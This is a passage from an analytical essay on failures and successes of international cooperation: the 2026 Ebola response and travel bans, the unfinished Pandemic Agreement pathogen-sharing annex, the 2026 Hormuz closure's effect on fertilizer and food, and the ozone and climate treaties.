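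An outbreak is much harder to stop when the response starts late. Mooring and colleagues simulated outbreaks in which health workers isolated 70 percent of patients from 24 May. With 50 deaths by that date, 6 percent of the simulated outbreaks passed 10,000 cases by 22 August; with 200 deaths, 42 percent did. The real outbreak grew more slowly, with about 4,200 confirmed cases on 10 August, but it had passed 10,000 by mid-November.

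WHO moved faster than in 2020. Its director-general declared the emergency before convening the expert committee, which had never happened before, according to Health Policy Watch. He also told other countries not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would switch to unmonitored crossings and aid teams would struggle to get in.

The next day a US order took effect that barred many foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, although South Sudan had no cases. By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some kind of restriction, according to *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026). Africanews (2026) reported in July that the United States had recently tightened its rules, even though Uganda had gone three weeks without a new case. Jean Kaseya, head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, complained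 that countries were being "penalized for transparency".

Kaseya also said that Africa had declared the outbreak early, which is hard to accept. Africa CDC itself criticised a "significant delay" in its report of 18 May, and Congo's health minister admitted that the first response had been inadequate, according to The Washington Times (2026). The complaint is stronger for Uganda, which controlled its outbreak and still faced the same ban as Congo. Other governments therefore had little reason to think that responding well would spare them.

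### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from using them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, which has left WHO, is outside the process.

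The annex is meant to settle an old dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation.

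Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026. On 22 May, five days after WHO declared the Ebola emergency, its member states extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union, which disagree about who should hold the samples and data and when a company starts to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum terms. In September, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, member states repeated their commitment to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member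 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that the bargain would hold. A company that wants to avoid its obligations can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and tracing which sample led to which product may be impractical. Love proposes that governments impose the duty to share when they approve a vaccine or allow its sale. That would be easier to enforce, but it depends on the governments with the most important markets, several of which put their own orders first in 2021.

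The annex would raise *H*, the help a country can expect if it reports an outbreak, without changing *T*. It would have done little for Congo in May 2026, when there was no approved Bundibugyo vaccine or drug to share.

### Did national measures protect people?

A government accused of selfishness can argue that its first duty is to its own citizens, and that closing borders and buying early saved lives. For COVID-19 this is partly right. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens, and had very few deaths until most adults could get vaccinated. WHO's statement about Ebola that travel restrictions have "no basis in science" is too sweeping as a general rule.

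New Zealand, an island country, closed its border to nearly everyone while it eliminated the virus at home. Travel bans on a few countries do much less. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) modelled a 90 percent cut in travel to and from mainland China and found that it only modestly changed the course of the epidemic unless countries also greatly reduced transmission at home. Countries imposed the Omicron bans after the variant had spread beyond southern Africa.

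The case for entry bans is even weaker for Ebola. CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* defends the American ban by saying that people may travel before they have symptoms. That is true, but they are not infectious until symptoms begin, which gives health officials time to monitor them. During the West African epidemic, only two people caught Ebola in the United States, both health workers treating a patient. Polity (2026) reported that the European Union saw no evidence that it needed extra border measures in 2026, even after Washington asked it to follow the American example. The American ban may have kept out an infected traveller or two. Most of the burden fell on Congolese, Ugandans and South Sudanese, who do not vote in the United States.

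Early vaccine purchases are easier to defend. They protected the people they were for, unlike the rice export bans of 2008, which largely cancelled one another out. They also paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which eventually increased supply for everybody. But governments could have paid for the factories and still shared the early doses more widely. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that distributing doses according to need across countries would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. If rich countries had also kept some restrictions in place for longer, which might have been unpopular with voters, the estimate rises to 3.8 million.

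## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026: a cascade that was predicted

The Ebola virus spread in Congo for months before health officials knew about it. By contrast, before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officials had told President Trump that Iran would probably respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Iran did so within days. The strait is a narrow passage between Iran and Oman that links the Persian Gulf to the ocean. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through it, along with up to 30 percent of internationally traded fertilizer. The closure set off a cascade that reached farms on other continents, but by December it had done less economic damage than many forecasters had feared.

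### Nine months of fighting over the strait

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours, the Revolutionary Guards warned ships by radio to stay out of the strait, and on 4 March Iran declared it closed. Insurers withdrew standard liability cover the next day, which kept most shipowners away. Oil rose above $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126.

A ceasefire on 8 April was supposed to reopen the strait, but talks failed and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on 13 April. Iran let commercial ships through on 17 April and stopped them again a day later. In June the two countries' presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The agreement broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked more ships, and the United States resumed its blockade. By mid-August traffic was again close to a standstill, as Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz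 traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*.

On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) compared visible traffic with the pre-war average of about 138 ships a day and cited a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November.

Far more oil was leaving the Gulf than public tracking data showed. Many tankers sail with their transponders off or under naval escort, and some shuttle oil to larger ships waiting beyond the strait. In mid-October, Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) put tracked tanker traffic 99 percent below normal. Yet Kpler, a ship-tracking firm, estimated that crude exports through the strait were at 77 percent of their usual level in late September and about 60 percent in early October. An estimate from early December, reported by EconoTimes, was 10–12 million barrels a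 day, at least half the pre-war flow.

### The warnings to President Trump

Days before the attack, Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, whether a full-scale attack was the right move, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. She said that killing the supreme leader could produce a harder-line government, and that Iran would probably close the strait and strike American forces and allies. Military leaders warned of casualties and depleted weapons stocks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also raised the possibility of a closure. Trump reportedly told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait, and that if it didn't, the US military could reopen it.

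Trump had reasons to go ahead. Senior aides and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told him that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. Iran had not carried out its earlier threats to close the strait, and had left it open during the 12-day war of 2025. A president who saw an Iranian bomb as a grave danger could reasonably accept some risk of a closure, so the closure alone does not prove that the decision was wrong.

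Accounts of what went wrong differ. In May, an NBC interviewer asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright why the United States had not secured the strait at the start. Wright said the military had first gone after Iran's air defences and industry, but did not say whether anyone had warned of a closure. *Ex-State Department Official Questions Chris Wright Account* (2paragraphs, 2026) reported two responses. The CNN reporter Zachary Cohen said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Aaron David Miller, who once worked in State Department intelligence, said there was "no way" the agencies had failed to cover the danger in their briefings, and suspected that Trump's advisers had not told him about it.

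Cohen thus describes a failure to see the danger, Miller a failure to pass on warnings, and the Wall Street Journal a failure to act on them. The newspaper relied partly on unnamed people who spoke once the war was going badly and may have wanted to show that they had been right. But there were also signs of danger that could not have been invented afterwards. Iran partly closed the strait in February as a warning, and tripled its oil exports for several days. Insurers raised the premium for a single transit from 0.125 percent of a ship's insured value to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent.

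Failure to act fits this case best, because even a president who accepted the risk could have prepared for it. The US Navy did not launch a mission to escort merchant ships out of the Gulf until 4 May, more than two months into the war, and Trump paused it two days later. Failure to see also played some part, since Trump seems to have misjudged how hard it would be to reopen the strait.

The share model explains less here than it did for pandemics. Much of the damage fell abroad. In 2024, an estimated 84 percent of the crude oil shipped through the strait went to Asia. But the United States also suffered heavy losses. By late August, 18 of its service members had died in combat-related operations, 756 had been wounded, and it had run down its emergency oil reserves. A president who counted only American losses still had good reason to prepare. The warnings Ynet describes also covered only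 the first steps of the cascade, and none concerned fertilizer.

### From gas and sulphur to fertilizer

Factories make most nitrogen fertilizer from natural gas. They first produce ammonia and then turn much of it into urea, which is easier to ship. Phosphate fertilizer needs sulphur, a by-product of oil refining and gas processing. Producers turn the sulphur into sulphuric acid, dissolve phosphate rock in the acid, and add ammonia to get diammonium phosphate, or DAP. The Gulf exports all of these except the phosphate rock, so the closure disrupted fertilizer production at several stages at once.

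Arita, Wang and Glauber (2026), in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, estimated that the closure blocked annual export capacity of about 21 million tonnes of urea and 4 million tonnes of diammonium phosphate. They put the Gulf's share of world urea exports at about 40 percent. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*, published in May, gives a figure of nearly a quarter for the Middle East, and an analyst quoted by the International Fertilizer Association says more than 30 percent. Sanctions leave gaps in the records of Iran's exports, which may explain some of the difference. Estimates for sulphur are closer together, at 40–50 percent of world exports.

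Fertiliser factories outside the Gulf soon had problems too. India made less urea and ammonia because it was short of liquefied gas. Egypt's nitrogen plants depend on gas from Israel, which had shut down gas production for fear of Iranian attacks. The Moroccan phosphate company OCP brought forward maintenance, probably because sulphur and ammonia were scarce. By August, the American producer Mosaic had cut phosphate output in Florida and Louisiana, according to S&P Global's *Sulfur scramble* (2026).

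Grain Farmers of Ontario's *Fertilizer Report March 2026* (2026) counted six of the ten largest urea exporters as unable or unwilling to export. This count overstates the world shortage because it includes Russia, whose sales to Canada the Canadian government had blocked, and Egypt, whose plants were only at risk.

Prices followed two different paths:

| Product | Spring 2026 | August–September 2026 |
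|---|---|---|
| Urea | Above $850 a tonne in April, up 80% since February | About $415 in the Gulf in August; nearing pre-war levels in September |
| DAP | Up 10–35% by the end of April, depending on the estimate | $915–935 a tonne in September |
| Sulphur | Twice the January price by April | More than twice the price at the end of February |
| Potash | About $350 a tonne | About $350 a tonne |

The August figures for urea and potash come from IFDC (2026), a fertilizer research organisation, and the September price of DAP comes from Clarksen (2026), *DAP holds at $915–935/t as phosphate stays tight while potash softens*. Most potash comes from Canada, Russia and Belarus rather than the Gulf, and its price barely moved, so a general rise in farm costs cannot explain what happened to urea and DAP prices. IFDC calculates that sulphur now makes up around 65 percent of the cash cost of producing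 DAP, up from 10–20 percent in the past.

### From fertilizer to planting and harvests

A fertilizer shortage takes much longer to reach food supplies than an oil shortage takes to reach petrol stations.

| Step | When | Time since the first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ships stop using the strait | Early March | Days |
| Urea prices peak | April | About two months |
| Brazilian farmers cut back on fertilizer | By July | Up to five months |
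| Main planting season in Brazil and Argentina | From September | Six months or more |
| Those crops reach the market | From early 2027 | Ten months or more |
| Next spring planting and harvest in the north | March to November 2027 | 12 to 20 months |

Northern farmers had already bought much of their fertilizer for 2026 when the war began. Pro Farmer (2026) cites a survey in which American maize growers who were more worried about fertilizer for their 2027 crop outnumbered those more worried about their 2026 crop by nearly two to one.

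Farmers in the southern hemisphere had less time. Argentina and Brazil account for 10 percent of the world's exports of wheat, 39 percent of maize and 66 percent of soybeans, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Both import a significant part of their fertilizer from the Gulf. The president of the fertilizer company Yara told S&P Global that Brazilian farmers had decided to invest less, especially in phosphate, because fertilizer prices had risen without a matching rise in grain prices.

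Some buyers switched from urea to ammonium sulphate. Agrolatam reported that urea imports from January to May fell 25 percent from a year earlier, to 1.58 million tonnes, while ammonium sulphate imports rose 15 percent, to about 2 million. But ammonium sulphate contains less than half as much nitrogen per tonne as urea, so the extra imports replaced less than a quarter of the nitrogen lost. Imports later in the year may have closed more of the gap.

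Using less fertilizer does not always shrink the harvest. Soil can hold phosphate from earlier years, so a farmer can often apply less for a season without losing much, and soybeans get most of their nitrogen from the air. Arita and colleagues point out that expensive fertilizer also encourages farmers to test their soil and waste less. They did not estimate the effect on yields, but Arita and Glauber had predicted that the shock would have a limited effect on grain markets and food prices.

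The African and South Asian countries that depend heavily on Gulf fertilizer and gas are the most vulnerable, according to *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026). India was exposed both because it buys almost 20 percent of the world's urea imports and because it needs imported gas to make its own urea. India and Pakistan subsidise fertilizer, so their governments bear much of the extra cost instead of farmers. Brazil's farmers don't have this protection, and poorer importing countries have less money to provide it.

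### Export limits made the shortage worse

Countries outside the Gulf could have eased the shortage by exporting more, but China halted all urea and phosphate exports through August, according to a March report by the risk-analysis firm RANE, *Assessing the Iran War's Impact on Global Fertilizer Supplies* (2026). RANE estimated that the halt removed 5–7 million tonnes of urea from the market, equal to roughly a quarter to a third of the Gulf's blocked annual capacity.

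Russia raised its export quota for finished fertilizers from 18.7 to 20 million tonnes for June to November, but extended a ban on sulphur exports through 2026. It also stopped Kazakhstan from exporting sulphur through Russia, which IFDC describes as an attempt to make Kazakhstan sell to Russian customers. Egypt and Indonesia kept rules that reserve part of their output for local farmers. Australia promised some importers compensation if prices fell after they bought, which secured its own supply but encouraged those importers to buy when fertilizer was scarcest.

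As with rice in 2008, export limits held down prices at home and raised them for everybody else. Arita and colleagues used a model of the world market to estimate how much further changes in policy would matter:

| Change in policy | Change in yearly exports (million tonnes) | Effect on price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly tighter export limits | Urea −1; DAP −1 | Urea +$29; DAP +$68 |
| Much tighter export limits | Urea −3.5; DAP −2.8 | Urea +$134; DAP +$224 |
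| New subsidies in South America and Southeast Asia | | Urea up to 5% higher; DAP +$19 |
| Existing export limits relaxed | Urea +6.1; DAP +1.6 | Urea below its pre-war price by early 2027; DAP lower, but still above its pre-war price |

The model's starting point already includes China's 2024 export limits, when China exported only 0.26 million tonnes of urea. The first two rows therefore leave out the effect of the biggest restriction. The last row gives a better idea of that effect, since China would supply 5 million of the extra 6.1 million tonnes of urea. If the model is right, China alone could have reversed much of the rise in urea prices by exporting more.

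Arita and colleagues conclude that export limits affect prices far more than subsidies do. For urea, this clearly holds only for severe limits, because new subsidies would raise its price about as much as slightly tighter limits would. These figures all come from simulations, and nobody has yet measured how much the 2026 restrictions raised prices.

In March the OECD (2026), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, advised governments not to impose new export restrictions. The International Chamber of Commerce's *When food stops moving* (2026) made the same case in September on behalf of business, which has an interest in open trade. China had approved some urea exports during the summer, and nitrogen prices fell.

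### What did not happen

In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) reported that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, although the strait was still largely closed. China's exports helped, and Gulf producers sent some fertilizer out by land. But prices also fell because farmers had bought less, and the drop did little to help those who had given up buying. Rabobank's *Semiannual fertilizer outlook* (2026) also found that prices had eased but that farmers were still struggling to afford fertilizer. Phosphate remained scarce because its makers could not get enough sulphur and had to compete for it with richer metals companies.

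The world economy also did better than economists had expected. The OECD revised its forecast for growth in 2026 several times:

| Date of forecast | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.9% |
| March 2026 | 2.9% |
| June | 2.8%, or 2.1% if the disruption lasted into 2027 |
| September | 2.9% |
| December | 3.2% |

Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) lists the OECD's reasons for the improvement, including government support, more energy from alternative sources, the use of stockpiles, and companies' ability to adapt. Investment in AI also helped. Meanwhile, Gulf exporters had found ways around the blockage, and in mid-October Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes briefly exceeded their pre-war level. This required naval escorts and record tanker rates, and it put crews in great danger.

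In March the OECD had indicated that without the war it might have raised its forecast by about 0.3 points, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Iran war erases global growth upgrade, fans inflation* (2026). That would have been 3.2 percent, the same as the December figure. The war may still have reduced growth, with the loss hidden by AI investment and government spending. The OECD expects G20 inflation to reach 3.9 percent in 2026, up from 3.4 percent in 2025. It also warned that some of the resilience had come "at the expense of buffers that are now wearing thin". Households had drawn on savings, governments had borrowed more, and energy stocks were low, so a second shock of the same size could do more harm.

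### How good were the forecasts?

The officials who predicted the closure were right, and researchers at North Dakota State University were broadly right about fertilizer prices. They estimated that a closure lasting through the second quarter could push urea to $850–900 a tonne and DAP above $800, as Noria Research reported early in the war. Urea passed $850 in April, and DAP was well above $800 by September.

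Forecasters did worse on how long each shortage would last. In its April outlook, the World Bank expected urea prices to rise nearly 60 percent in 2026 and DAP prices only about 6 percent. By September, only urea was cheap again. The World Bank had named sulphur as a risk, and its forecast may prove closer to the full-year averages, but it expected the bigger problem in the wrong market. Arita and colleagues also expected urea to stay above its pre-war price until the end of the year.

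The OECD's gloomiest scenario was not really tested. Its *Global economic outlook weakens amid energy shock and rising inflationary pressures* (2026) made the scenario conditional on disruption to Gulf energy production and exports persisting well into 2027. The war went on, but exports partly recovered. The Business Standard's *OECD cuts 2026 global growth forecasts over Mideast war fallout* instead says growth could fall to 2.1 percent if the war continued into the next year. With no peace in sight in early December, that figure looks far too pessimistic, so readers of this shorter version could easily think the forecast had failed.

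Forecasts were most accurate about the first steps of the cascade. Iran could close the strait in days, too quickly for anyone to build a new ammonia plant. Over the following months, shipowners found other routes, China changed its policy, and farmers changed what they bought. Forecasters who knew how much fertilizer normally passed through the strait knew how much the world could lose, but not how much of that people would replace.

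It is too early to tell whether the forecasts of damage to food supplies were right. Rabobank warned in September that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world, was also threatening crops. If harvests are poor in 2027, people who predicted a food crisis will probably claim to have been right, even if drought caused most of the damage. A fairer test would compare farms that had similar weather but used different amounts of phosphate.

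## The ozone treaty and the climate treaties: when states act in advance

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz within days, as American officials had expected. The danger to the ozone layer was slower and less certain. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit a group of widely used chemicals before scientists had confirmed that these were destroying atmospheric ozone. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Governments have been negotiating about the climate for almost as long, yet greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025.

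### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can go on to destroy more. With less ozone, more of the radiation that causes skin cancer reaches the ground, no matter which country released the CFCs.

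The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The danger then seemed to shrink. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4 percent. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

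Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected winds or solar activity, so the negotiators left the hole out of their case for a treaty. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and gathered strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. Scientists announced the findings two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.

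The signatories agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, although industry had no commercial substitute for many uses. They also agreed to review the limits as the science developed. By 1992 they had replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

### Why the United States wanted a treaty

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the controls were worth to Americans, mainly in avoided deaths from skin cancer:

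| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All members carry out the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

By the share model, the United States should have acted even if nobody else did. It stood to gain another $2.2 trillion if other countries joined, so it had a strong reason to press them. The agency published its final figures only in 1988, but the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations. The estimated benefits run to 2165 and depend on how one values deaths in the distant future. Even if the agency overestimated them tenfold, acting alone would have returned more than six times its cost.

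American industry also came to support a treaty. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market. American producers feared that Congress would restrict them but not their European competitors, so they preferred limits that applied to everyone.

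### How many countries stay in a treaty

Most countries had much less to gain than the United States. Economists use a simple model to work out how many would stay in a treaty that nobody can force them to keep. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. If one of them cuts its pollution, it pays *c*, and every country, including itself, gains *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no country cuts alone. If *k* countries form a treaty and all cut, each gains *k* × *b* and pays *c*, so the treaty is worth having once

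*k* × *b* ≥ *c*, or *k* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If *c* is $2.5 billion and *b* is $1 billion, the smallest worthwhile treaty has three members.

| Members | Each member's net gain | What a member would get by leaving | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.5 billion | Nothing, because the other two would stop cutting | No |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion, because the other three would carry on | Yes |
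| 100 | $97.5 billion | $99 billion, because the other 99 would carry on | Yes |

A country that leaves a large treaty saves $2.5 billion and loses only the $1 billion benefit of its own cut. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain, and the world gets 3 percent of the gains from full cooperation. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that such groups hold together because members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which it calls a carrot and a stick. In this example, the threat of doing less keeps a country in only when its departure would end the treaty.

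The model predicts larger treaties when countries have less to gain from cooperating. If *c* were $90.5 billion, 91 countries would stay in, but each country would gain only $9.5 billion even from full cooperation. Large membership can therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little beyond what countries would do anyway.

Barrett (1998) argues that the difficulty of deterring free riders limits cooperation more than the difficulty of enforcing compliance. A government can avoid a treaty's obligations without violating them if it can stay out of the treaty or withdraw.

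### What the trade limits changed

The Montreal Protocol put countries that didn't join at an economic disadvantage by restricting their trade with members. It barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to non-members or importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

Suppose that in the example above, whenever a member and a non-member stop trading, each loses $0.15 billion. A country that joins still loses $1.5 billion on its own cut. If *m* other countries are already members, joining lets it keep its trade with them, but it loses its trade with the 99 − *m* countries outside. It gains by joining if

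0.15 × *m* − 0.15 × (99 − *m*) > 1.5, or *m* > 54.5.

A country does better inside the treaty only if at least 55 others have joined. Both full membership and no membership are stable, so the trade limits have turned a collective action problem into a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a public good does this only "at best". If each lost trading relationship cost just $0.01 billion, a country would stay out even after all the others had joined.

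In this coordination game, no country wants to be among the first to join. A *minimum participation clause*, under which obligations begin only once enough countries have joined, removes the risk of joining early. If the treaty in the example took effect at 56 members, countries that ratified earlier would have no obligations until then, and afterwards no member would gain by leaving. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, and it did so on 1 January 1989.

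The threat also has to be believable, since members lose trade too if they carry it out. Members had a reason to carry it out with CFCs, because a country that closed its CFC factories did not want foreign producers to take over its customers. A believable threat may never have to be used. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) describes how the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus after the United States broke world trade rules with its steel tariffs. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

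China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out of the ozone treaty at first. In 1990 rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra cost to poorer members of switching away from the banned chemicals. Poorer members also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026, members approved $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

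In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) attributes much of the ozone treaty's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. But the trade limits and the fund began within about a year of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each did to bring in poorer countries. For the United States, the health benefits alone were reason enough to act.

### Kyoto and Paris

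Climate negotiators faced a harder problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories everywhere. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett (1998) expected the total benefits for all countries to exceed the costs if governments made the cuts as cheaply as possible, but he warned that they might not do so.

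| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | Every member, with more time for poorer ones | Industrial countries | Each country sets its own pledge |
| How long the limits last | Permanently | 2008–2012 at first | Countries make new pledges every five years |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals and some products | None | None |
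| Penalty for missing a target | Possible loss of trading rights under the treaty | A deeper cut in the next period | None |

Barrett's 2008 article argues that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, get members to comply, and do both while requiring large cuts. Kyoto failed all three tests. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries joined because it required no cuts from them. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and by 2005 they were already 29 percent lower, so it had spare permits to sell. Canada had promised a 6 percent cut from 1990, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above the target. It later withdrew from the treaty, which let it escape the penalty for missing its target.

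Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, considered this minimum much too low, and the treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States. The American refusal gave the remaining countries more bargaining power. Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, which weakened the limits further.

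The negotiators in Paris stopped trying to impose limits and let each country choose its own. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett called enforcement the biggest challenge for agreements of this kind, because governments are tempted to free ride and want assurance that others will act. He and Dannenberg had tested the Paris method in another laboratory game, in which players reviewed one another's pledges. According to Barrett (2016), the reviews led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and began leaving again in January 2025.

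The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid warming by more than 1.5°C, the level that the Paris Agreement aims for. Its text, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares countries' new pledges with the cuts that would limit peak warming to about 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100:

| Year | Cut needed from 2025 emissions | Cut if countries fully carry out their new pledges |
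|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Countries' pledges would reduce that only to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

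### Have the pledges done better than the model predicts?

If only three countries in a hundred were willing to cut emissions, warming would probably be heading well above 2.8°C. UNEP said in 2025 that projections at the time of the Paris talks had been 3–3.5°C. In its 2026 report, it adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and that there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

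Defenders of repeated pledges say the treaty-size model leaves out how cooperation can develop over time. Keohane (2016) conceded that UN climate talks had so far produced much talk and little action, but suggested that partial efforts could build confidence and lead to larger cuts. Costs can change too. Early buyers of solar panels, such as Germany, helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply, which lowered *c* for every other country. Where *c* falls below *b*, a country gains by cutting emissions even if no other country does. Clean power also reduces air pollution and fuel imports, so a government may have good reason to build solar farms even if it ignores the climate.

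This is a fair objection to the prediction that only three countries will act. It is weaker as a defence of the Paris Agreement, because Germany's subsidies and China's solar industry both began before 2015. Nobody can observe how fast solar power would have grown without the agreement. Cheap panels also do little to cut emissions from cement, cattle or aircraft, where countries still have a reason to wait for others to act first.

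In his 2008 article, Barrett recommended separate treaties for individual gases and industries, each with enforcement suited to it. The clearest example since then is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Montreal Protocol. HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They are harmless to ozone but warm the climate strongly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. According to an analysis cited by IISD, a research institute that follows the talks, the protocol's original measures should avoid up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment should avoid another 0.3–0.5°C by 2100.

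Trade limits would be harder to apply to carbon. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making two identical steel beams may have caused very different emissions. Since January 2026, the European Union's carbon border charge has applied to imports of steel, cement and several other goods. Barrett argued that such a charge can stop foreign competitors from benefiting from laxer rules but would not end free riding, because a country can pay the charge on its exports and keep polluting at home. *Earth stewardship* describes a stronger measure proposed by Nordhaus, a club whose members give one another trade benefits that outsiders do not get. Barrett doubts that governments would carry out severe trade restrictions or accept them as legitimate.

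### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop making it for such uses by 2010, and their official reports showed almost no production. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25 percent and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

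The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, researchers using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase.

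The treaty's reporting system could not have found these emissions, because it relies on governments to report what they know. Measurements of the air revealed them, and China acted within about a year, even though the other members imposed no trade penalty. But the increase had begun roughly six years before it was discovered. Scientists could not locate the rest of the new emissions, partly because they had no monitoring stations near many of the possible sources.

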